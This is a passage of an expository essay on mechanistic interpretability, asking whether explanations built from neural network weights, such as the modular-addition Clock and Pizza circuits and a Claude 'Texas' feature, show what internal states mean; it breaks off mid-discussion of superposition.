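# Explaining neural networks from their weights up, and whether such explanations show what their internal states mean

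## The claim to be judged and the levels it crosses

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn inputs into outputs through long sequences of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the general form of the arithmetic, and an automatic training process then sets the numbers used in it, billions of them in a large network. Nobody can tell from the design alone how a trained network arrives at a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the numbers inside the network. Researchers often describe their findings in words normally used for minds, saying for example that a network represents a colour or has a goal. Whether facts about the numbers support those words is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one, and philosophers were debating the same question about brains well before anyone asked it about software.

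*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that they can see and manipulate an internal step at which the model represents "Texas".

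The statement "This activation pattern represents Texas" contains at least four claims. The first is that the network has a part that one can pick out as a unit and find again on other inputs. The second is that this part is a cause, meaning that the output would have been different if the part had been in a different state. The third is that the part has a role in an algorithm. Here, the algorithm goes from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and the part holds the intermediate result. The fourth is that the part is about Texas the place, rather than the word "Texas" or a loose set of things associated with Texas.

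Each of these four claims can be true while the next is false. A pattern might appear reliably whenever a prompt concerns Texas, yet have no effect on anything downstream. It might have an effect, but only by directly raising the probability of the word "Austin", without any step from state to capital. It might serve as the intermediate result in that step and still fit the description "places whose capital is Austin" as well as it fits "Texas". Labeling the pattern "Texas" from the start tends to hide the fact that establishing one of these claims does not establish the others.

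### Weights, activations and layers

The smallest unit of the arithmetic is the neuron, which is only a formula despite its name. It multiplies each incoming number x by a fixed number w, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The fixed numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The result a is an activation, which changes with the input. Suppose w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −1, and f is the common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 4. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 3 give −2, which f turns into 0. So a claim that some weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas is about a lasting property of the network, whereas a claim that an activation pattern represents Texas is about what happens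 while the network processes one prompt.

Neurons are arranged in layers. All the neurons in a layer receive the same list of numbers, and their activations form the list the next layer receives.

Language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers, thousands of entries long in a large model. Each layer then changes these lists in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that something computed at "Dallas" can reach the last word of the prompt. The feed-forward step, made of neurons like the one above, works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list at the final position into a score for each token in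 the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the network's only output. A separate routine picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Single neurons are often poor candidates for the part that represents Texas, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that they can treat as one unit. A direction specifies how much of each neuron's activation to add together. With two neurons, it might be 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, so activations of 4 and 2 give the feature a strength of 4. Researchers also use "feature" for whatever the pattern responds to, such as a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues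 (2025) recommend two terms from philosophy instead: the vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. Here the activations 4 and 2 belong to the vehicle, and Texas is the content if the claim is right.

### Two meanings of "level"

Writers on brains and networks say that an explanation moves "up a level" when it goes from numbers to something more readable. *Levels* (Craver, 2015) lists many meanings that scientists give the word, including levels of size, processing and organisation. Two of the meanings bear on the Texas claim, and it matters which one a speaker has in mind.

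One scheme of levels comes from David Marr, who studied vision and published it in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of representation and algorithm, it has a way of writing numbers and a procedure suited to it. With decimal numerals, it adds the last digits first and carries when the sum is too large; with Roman numerals, it would need another procedure. At the level of implementation, it is a physical device, perhaps made with gears or silicon. Someone can know that a machine adds without knowing how it adds, and two machines that use the same procedure may have no physical parts in common.

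Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the scheme to neural networks. They take implementation to be the multiplication by the weights and the way the chips carry it out. Researchers already know essentially everything about this level, since they can read off each number exactly, but they lack such knowledge of the two levels above it. The procedure "find the state, then find its capital" belongs to the algorithmic level, Marr's middle level, which includes a choice of representation. Someone who writes down an algorithm with a variable named *state* and gives it the value *Texas* has already put in a meaning by using a name that the arithmetic did not supply.

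Knowing what task a system performs, which is the top level of the scheme, also does not establish what its internal states mean. A network could perform the capital-finding task with a stored link straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and have no internal state about Texas. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, finds the three-way division promising but misleading, and notes that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called the same levels semantic, syntactic and physical. Calling the top level "semantic" makes it easy to confuse a system's task with the meaning of its states.

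Craver reads Marr's levels as levels of realisation, meaning that they are different descriptions of the same system, all true of the whole system at once. The hardware carries out the algorithm rather than causing it. His example of how context matters is a routine that subtracts. Because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference between two logarithms, the routine can be used to divide if the numbers it receives stand for logarithms. Its steps are the same in both uses, so inspecting them alone would not reveal what the numbers stand for.

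The other meaning of "level" concerns parts and wholes. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) defines one item as being at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. Craver's example is an animal learning to run through a maze. The animal's performance is the top level. One component of it is the work of the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a kind of map. One component of that work is the strengthening of connections between certain cells, and one component of that strengthening is the behaviour of a particular receptor molecule.

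Such levels are local, meaning that they exist only relative to some behaviour one wants to explain. Craver therefore thinks that we can't rank the hippocampus above or below a piece of the kidney. A part counts as a component only if it contributes to that behaviour. In Craver's example, a pool player's arm muscles contribute to the shot, but his hair does not, though it is also part of him. Likewise, thousands of neurons may be active while the model processes the Dallas prompt, but those that make no difference to the answer are parts of the network and not components of this mechanism. The behaviour also depends on how the components are organised. Shuffling all the weights at random would leave their number and average unchanged but destroy the network's capacity to name capitals.

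In the specimen, the part-whole levels run from the model continuing the prompt with "Austin", through groups of features, to individual activations and the weights that connect them, and then down to transistors. Marr's levels apply at any of these scales, since one can describe the task, the procedure and the realisation of the whole model or of one small piece of it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the amount of detail in a description is independent of both physical scale and Marr's levels.

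### Causing a state and making it up

The phrase "a causal chain from weights to representations" conflates two relations, causation and constitution. Craver and Bechtel distinguish them with an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. A cookbook explained that microwaves make the molecules in food move, and that the molecules then rub against each other and produce heat by friction. The cookbook was right that microwaves cause the motion, but wrong to treat the heat as a further effect, because the motion of the molecules constitutes the heat.

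Craver and Bechtel argue that causes operate within a level, and that the relation between levels is that of parts making up a whole. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be separate things, and a whole is not separate from its parts. Causes normally come before their effects, but a whole and its parts exist at the same time. Causation also usually runs one way: a virus produces spots, but the spots do not produce the virus. But any change in a mechanism as a whole is also a change in some of its parts, and vice versa. Craver and Bechtel admit that these reasons are not decisive, since one could stretch the concept of a cause to cover the relation between levels. For judging claims about networks, whether we call that relation causal matters less than the fact that showing that parts make up a whole takes different evidence from showing that one thing causes another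 within a level.

Their cases come mostly from biology, but the distinction applies fairly easily to neural networks. In the earlier example, two neurons had activations of 4 and 2, and the feature had a strength of 4. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces the feature's strength to 1.6. This fall is the change in the neuron described in other terms, since nothing travelled from the neuron to the feature and no time passed. If the value of a neuron two layers later also changes, that is an effect in the ordinary sense, because an earlier state of the network has made a difference to a later one.

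Weights are involved in both causing and making up parts of the network, and the two are easily confused. Training causes the weights to have their values. A weight in an early layer also helps cause activations in later layers, much as a pipe's width affects the flow further along. Here one part of the network affects another, and neither contains the other. But the activations at a given moment make up the representing state, and the weights make up the standing machinery that produces and uses it. In making up these things, neither the activations nor the weights act as lower-level causes of the representation.

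Craver and Bechtel point out that experiments encourage this mix-up. To find out whether something is a component of a mechanism, scientists remove or stimulate it and watch the whole mechanism. They do much the same to find out whether one thing causes another. Interpretability researchers routinely work this way. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article on the Claude study, describes an intervention (a deliberate change to an internal state). The researchers replaced the values that stood for "antonym" with values that stood for "synonym", and the model, prompted for the opposite of "small", gave "little" instead of "large". This is good evidence that the altered state affects the output, but it doesn't show how. Removing a part gives even weaker evidence. According to Craver and Bechtel, a deficit after the removal only suggests that the part belongs to the mechanism,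 because the part may have been a background condition. For example, switching off a network component that only keeps later activations within their usual range could ruin the answer "Austin", even if the component has nothing to do with Texas.

They advise splitting a claim that seems to cross levels into a claim about causes and a claim about what makes up what. When a heart attack kills someone, the heart stops, which keeps oxygen from reaching the tissues, which causes the tissues to stop working. The resulting state of the body is death itself, not a cause of it. For the Texas claim, one would trace the activations forward from "Dallas", layer by layer, and then say which of them together make up the labelled state.

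Craver and Bechtel leave open whether the same treatment covers the last part of the claim, that the state is about Texas. They discuss the dying man in the film *Citizen Kane* who remembers his childhood sled, and they grant that the interesting thing about the memory is its content. They observe that people who think no mechanism could explain content will also deny that content sits at a higher level than neurons in the same hierarchy, and they do not try to refute these people. So it would be rash to treat "is about Texas" as one more step up from parts to wholes. The relation between a vehicle and its content may be of another kind altogether, and an argument for it has to come from something other than a finer decomposition.

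### What a mechanistic explanation has to supply

The idea of mechanism used here comes from philosophers of biology and neuroscience. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a paper on explainable AI, summarises what they agree on. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised, and shows how these together produce the behaviour being explained. To reach one, researchers break the behaviour into smaller operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a part (localisation). Sometimes they then build a working model from the parts they think they have found (recomposition).

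Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this to define mechanistic interpretability as the field that produces explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions.

- They are *model-level*. They explain why the network assigns the probabilities it does, and leave aside the routine that picks a token or any other software around the network.
- They are *ontic*, which means that they refer to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions that help a person predict the output.
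- They are *causal-mechanistic*. They go through the process step by step, in a continuous chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- They are *falsifiable*, so that some possible experiment could show them to be wrong.

The third condition excludes many proposed explanations. Saying that a pattern correlates with prompts about Texas reports a statistical finding, and saying that the pattern is there in order to find the capital explains it by purpose, but neither describes the process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, or match between explanation and network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is faithful in their stronger sense to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations. A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a two-step procedure through "Texas"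 give the same output for this prompt, so only the stronger kind of match can distinguish them.

Few published explanations reach this standard. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies find a component that causally affects the behaviour but don't say what the component does. They cite a case in which researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but intervening there turned out to be a poor way of editing the fact. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful about how much their Claude study shows. They write that their diagrams, including the one with the Texas step, trace the chain of intermediate steps "partially" and supply hypotheses, which they then test by disturbing the model.

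How bad that is depends on what counts as a gap. Every explanation leaves something out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision, which depends on the interpreter's purpose. The sensible reading of their demand is that no step may be missing at the chosen scale. An account in terms of features can leave out transistors, but it has to explain how the "Dallas" feature leads to the "Texas" feature, not just draw an arrow between them.

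Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, which researchers try to uncover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. In biology, they argue, one activity can be a simple component for one purpose and a whole mechanism for another, and the best division is the one that most helps with understanding, prediction and control. If they are right, two divisions of the same model could be equally useful even though only one contained a unit for Texas. Anyone asking whether the model contains a representation of Texas would then have to specify which division they meant.

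### Are networks the right sort of thing?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, because training has given these systems an organisation that nobody designed. They argue that tools that explain one output at a time will not reveal this organisation. They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Pointing out that the label influenced the output does not explain why the model relied on the label. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

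Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1, which Chris Olah and colleagues investigated. The circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour, spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The team traced how units that respond to simple edges feed units for lines, which in turn feed units for curves. To rule out that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects, they showed them artificial curves in varying colours and fills. Then they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they believed they had found, and it responded to test images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

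That seems fair for the parts and their roles. But the question of content is unusually easy for curves, because the curve is in the image and an experimenter can draw many curves while varying everything else. Texas does not appear in the Dallas prompt, and an experimenter cannot show it to the model in varied forms, so the method that settled the question for curves does not carry over directly.

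Rabiza considers the objection that neural networks are not genuine mechanisms. According to this objection, a full mechanistic explanation should include the physical details, but a network is a formal specification that ordinary chips simulate by multiplying tables of numbers, and no physical object corresponds to each neuron. He replies that one can treat an account of the network as a mechanism sketch, which deliberately omits some structure, and that computing devices are mechanisms whose function is to manipulate symbols by rules, whatever they are made of. Even a Turing machine that exists only on paper has a tape and a reading head whose organised activities explain what it computes.

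The reply is good enough for present purposes. The same weights produce the same activations on different chips, apart from rounding, so physical detail below the level of activations can hardly determine whether one of them represents Texas. But the reply does raise some difficulty for the demand for ontic explanations, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as mathematical objects and also want explanations to consist of real, physical entities. These positions are compatible only if, as Rabiza suggests, the numbers approximately describe what some physical machine is doing.

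### The criterion and the order of questions

Even a complete account of a system's mechanism would leave open what its internal states mean. A system meets the semantic interpretability criterion if one can systematically assign meanings to those states. "Systematically" rules out inventing a new label for each case. If a scheme reads one pattern as Texas, we should be able to use it to predict the corresponding pattern for a prompt about Oakland, and the scheme should still work there. Stronger versions of the criterion also require the states to cause behaviour in a way that fits their assigned meanings.

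Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, offer a related test for whether a single pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information in its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the input, so that inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property leads the model to treat the input as having it. This last requirement is needed because a state that could never be wrong about Texas would not represent Texas.

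Someone who has to judge a claim of this form can take the questions in the following order.

1. Identify the part. Which activations, in which layer and at which position in the text, and how did the researchers pick them out?
2. Trace the causes by intervening on the part, and check whether the output changes in the particular way the claim predicts or merely gets worse.
3. Say what each part does, until the steps join up from input to output at the chosen scale.
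4. Map the mechanism onto an algorithm, stating which internal states correspond to which variables.
5. Test the mapping against rivals, including the possibility that the interpreter could have made almost any algorithm fit.
6. Ask what the variable is about, and why it is Texas and not one of the neighbouring candidates.

If we can't answer one of the six questions, we can claim only what the earlier answers support. If a pattern passes the second question but no later one, it is a cause of the answer "Austin", but nobody yet knows its role. Showing that the model *believes* that Dallas is in Texas would take more than answering all six questions, because a belief is an attitude to a whole proposition, and a pattern for Texas is at most one ingredient of it.

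## Reading a mechanism off the weights: a small network that adds

Researchers have come closest to tracing every step from a network's weights to its algorithm with a toy network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. This is called addition modulo 113, and a clock does the same with 12 in place of 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task and then worked out the procedure the networks had learned.

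The main network Nanda and colleagues studied takes three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, which are separate units within the attention step, and 512 neurons in the feed-forward step. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network couldn't have stored the answers to thousands of sums it had never seen, so it must contain some more general procedure.

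### Addition as rotation

The procedure places the numbers on a circle. It gives each number x the angle wx, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 14, they go round 14 times, and each still has its own position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, taking the remainder needs no separate step. The network does this in four steps.

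1. *Embedding.* Each token has a list of 128 numbers, its embedding, which training sets. For a handful of frequencies, the embeddings of a and b contain cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of two points on the circle.
2. *Products.* The attention and feed-forward steps multiply these values with each other, which gives cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb) and the two mixed products.
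3. *Angle sum.* School trigonometry turns the products into the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
4. *Scores.* For each candidate answer c, the output weights supply the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc). The network computes cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). It adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

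A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the last expression is highest exactly where c is the remainder of a+b.

The second step is the least obvious, because a transformer mostly multiplies activations by fixed weights, not by other activations. Attention is an exception, because a head computes what share of its information to take from each position and multiplies the information by that share, and here both depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the share each head gives to a is close to one half plus a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb) and a multiple of sin(wa) − sin(wb). This formula accounts for about 98% or more of the variation in every head. Two of the heads carry cosines and sines of the same frequency as those in their shares, so the multiplication yields the products that the third step needs. The other two only make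 the embedded values larger.

### The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7

With modulus 7 and k = 1, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The third step then gives:

cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

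These are the coordinates of 1 on the same circle, which is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The network combines them with the coordinates of each candidate to produce the scores.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Using a different single frequency would not widen the gap. At k = 14, for example, the numbers 8 away from the right answer also score about 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113.

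Different frequencies give nearly top scores to different wrong answers, so combining them helps. At k = 35, a number 8 away from the right answer lies almost opposite it on the circle and scores −0.990. If the network adds the scores from the two frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and that wrong answer gets about 0.01. The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. This lead of 2.4 is much safer than a lead of 0.002, which could easily disappear in the errors because each step in a real network is only approximately right.

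McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely follows a logarithmic curve. Networks with a single frequency turned up rarely, and only at the edge of the training settings they tried.

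### Evidence that the network works this way

The derivation shows that a network could add this way. To show that theirs does, Nanda and colleagues began with its weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embeddings. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights that map the neurons to the scores form a table of 113 by 512 numbers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size.

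Next they checked the activations by measuring the fraction of variance explained, which is 100% when a formula captures all the variation in a quantity. In each of the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights use, a single term of the form cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance. The five cosines of the fourth step together explain 95% of the variance in the final scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products and squares of waves at one frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

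To test whether these patterns are causes, they removed parts of the computation, which is called ablation, and measured the loss. The loss is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to right answers, and about 4.7 when it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
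| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else does no harm. This effect is much more specific than the general damage that breaking any important component might cause. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, showed the same pattern with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

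Two of the replacements make the network better, which is a slight problem for the description because a perfect match would leave the loss unchanged. Most likely, the description captures the part of the network that performs the addition and omits other computation that slightly interferes with it. The omitted computation includes whatever the remaining 79 neurons do, for which nobody has offered a formula.

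The account also applies to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network saved throughout training, measuring how well each did with only the five frequencies used by the final network, and how badly without them. Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, but the network came to depend more and more on those frequencies. The circuit was therefore forming well before performance on unseen pairs improved. The sudden jump came later, when weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that such measures have been demonstrated most completely for grokking. It also notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, and Nanda and colleagues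 admit that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

Nobody has fully explained why training arrives at waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer a partial answer for a simpler two-layer network. They prove that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner is the one that happened to start out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis presupposes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Waves can solve the task, but that doesn't mean training must find them. The training method also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that a different learning rule spread the networks' dependence over more frequencies in networks trained modulo 31.

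### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure described so far the Clock and report that closely related networks use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives a and b the same fixed share whatever their values. With constant shares, a head can't multiply one input by the other, which removes the obvious source of the products needed in the Clock's second step.

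The alternative, the Pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between a and b. This midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre, on a line through the centre whose angle is w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same remainder share such a line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. Two things remain to be done. The angle is half of what it should be, and the midpoint may be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a minus sign on the coordinates makes no difference to it. Neurons can compute absolute values easily with the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually called ReLU. The final score is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance from the centre:

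Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For modulus 7 and k = 1, the two procedures give these scores to the right answer, which is 1 in every row.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The wrong answers' scores shrink by the same factor, so the right answer still scores highest. But its lead is small when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and zero when they are exactly opposite. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A network that uses the Pizza therefore depends on several circles, because numbers that are far apart on one can be closer together on another.

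Zhong and colleagues found these signs in their network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, against 75% for the Clock. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, while the network with ordinary attention stayed at 100% with three. When the researchers varied attention gradually from constant to ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some appeared to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained had properly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

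All these networks could add perfectly, so a test of their answers would not have told them apart.

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the Pizza's neurons double the angle by running every possible input, but they did not explain how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Its response contains a wave shifted by some angle, and the wave in its output weights is shifted by almost exactly twice that angle. The shifts are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons' outputs works like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. That area is a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. He and colleagues found the same doubled shifts in their two-layer network and proved that the individual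 neurons' errors cancel out when the shifts are evenly spread.

### One algorithm or two?

More recently, McCracken and colleagues disputed the split between Clock and Pizza. They examined the inputs to the neurons, before the ReLU, in networks of both kinds and in plain feed-forward networks. In the first layer, nearly every neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency, with no product of the two.

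This measurement and that of Nanda and colleagues may both be correct, although they seem to contradict each other. Nanda and colleagues fitted products to their neurons' activations after the ReLU, and applying a curved or bent function to a sum can create products. Squaring is the simplest case, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². The account of the second step needs revising, because the neurons may do more of the multiplying, and attention less, than the Clock story suggests.

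Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one supposedly a Clock and the other supposedly a Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons filled a disc, as one would expect from averaging, rather than tracing the circle that the Clock account implies. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

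Their evidence is strong for networks whose neurons fit the simple wave pattern, which their proof assumes, but it has little bearing on the networks with lines and tangled curves. The score differences that Zhong and colleagues measured are still real, though they may not reflect two different procedures.

Whether the networks share one algorithm also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent at a chosen level of abstraction if every network that implements one also implements the other. McCracken and colleagues choose a high level. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, for example, is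 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The Clock and the Pizza are both versions of this scheme, but they still differ in their individual operations, because the Clock multiplies the inputs and the Pizza averages them.

The Clock account fitted the weights and the scores closely and survived ablation, but researchers still had to revise one of its middle steps. Since this happened with a one-layer network whose task is perfectly understood, accounts of larger networks probably have similar gaps. There is a separate, more general problem of how far several explanations can fit the same network, which comes up again with the tests of a mapping.

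### What the tokens stand for

Even if the remaining disputes about the mechanism were settled, we would not know that the network adds numbers, because we can't tell from the steps alone what the tokens stand for. The same is true of Craver's subtraction routine.

The network receives each token as a list of 113 entries, with a one in a single place and zeros elsewhere. In this format, the token for 3 is no more similar to the token for 4 than to the token for 90. The order on the circle comes entirely from the training examples, in which a particular token follows each pair. Replacing the names "0" to "112" with those of 113 villages along a ring road would require no change to the weights.

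If 0 is Sunday, 1 is Monday, and so on, the modulus 7 calculation above shows that five days after Wednesday is Monday. If the tokens are instead the notes of a scale starting from C, it shows that five steps up from F is D. The tokens could also be seven meaningless marks that someone combined in a table for no purpose. The cosines, products and scores are the same in all these cases. Zhong and colleagues introduce the Clock with a meeting that starts at 10, lasts 3 hours and ends at 1. In that reading, the first token is a time of day and the second is a length of time, although the network uses the same embeddings for both.

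Even if the tokens stand for numbers, the addition table doesn't fully determine which numbers they are. In addition modulo 7, for example, multiplying every label by 3 and taking the remainder turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true, and every other sum in the table stays true as well. So the token we call 3 could just as well stand for 2, as long as the others are relabelled by the same rule. Modulo 113 there are 112 such relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing, and only zero keeps its label under all of them.

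McCracken and colleagues use this kind of relabelling to make neurons easier to compare, since it can turn any frequency into 1 when the modulus is prime. If we multiply each of the main network's token labels by 14, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. The weights have not changed, so a neuron's frequency depends on how we name the tokens as well as on the weights.

The mechanism does rule out many readings, because an acceptable one has to preserve the whole pattern of sums. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, swapping the labels 3 and 4 turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 4 + 5 = 1, which is false. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, have this kind of structure in mind when they attribute "principled understanding" to a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit connecting them. In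 this network, though, the principle would be about moving around a circle of 113 places. Whether those places stand for numbers, hours or nothing at all must depend on something besides the arithmetic, such as how the network came about or what people use it for.

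## Choosing parts and tracing causes in a large language model

The network that adds was small enough for researchers to fit a formula to most of its neurons. Nobody can do that for a language model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, because few of its neurons do only one thing. Before tracing how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", researchers have to decide what to count as its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that when an explanation fails a test, researchers may have to revise their choice of parts as well as their guesses about them.

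### Why neurons and weights are poor parts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

For example, if a network with only two activations has to represent three things, it can give each one a direction 120 degrees from the others.

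| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

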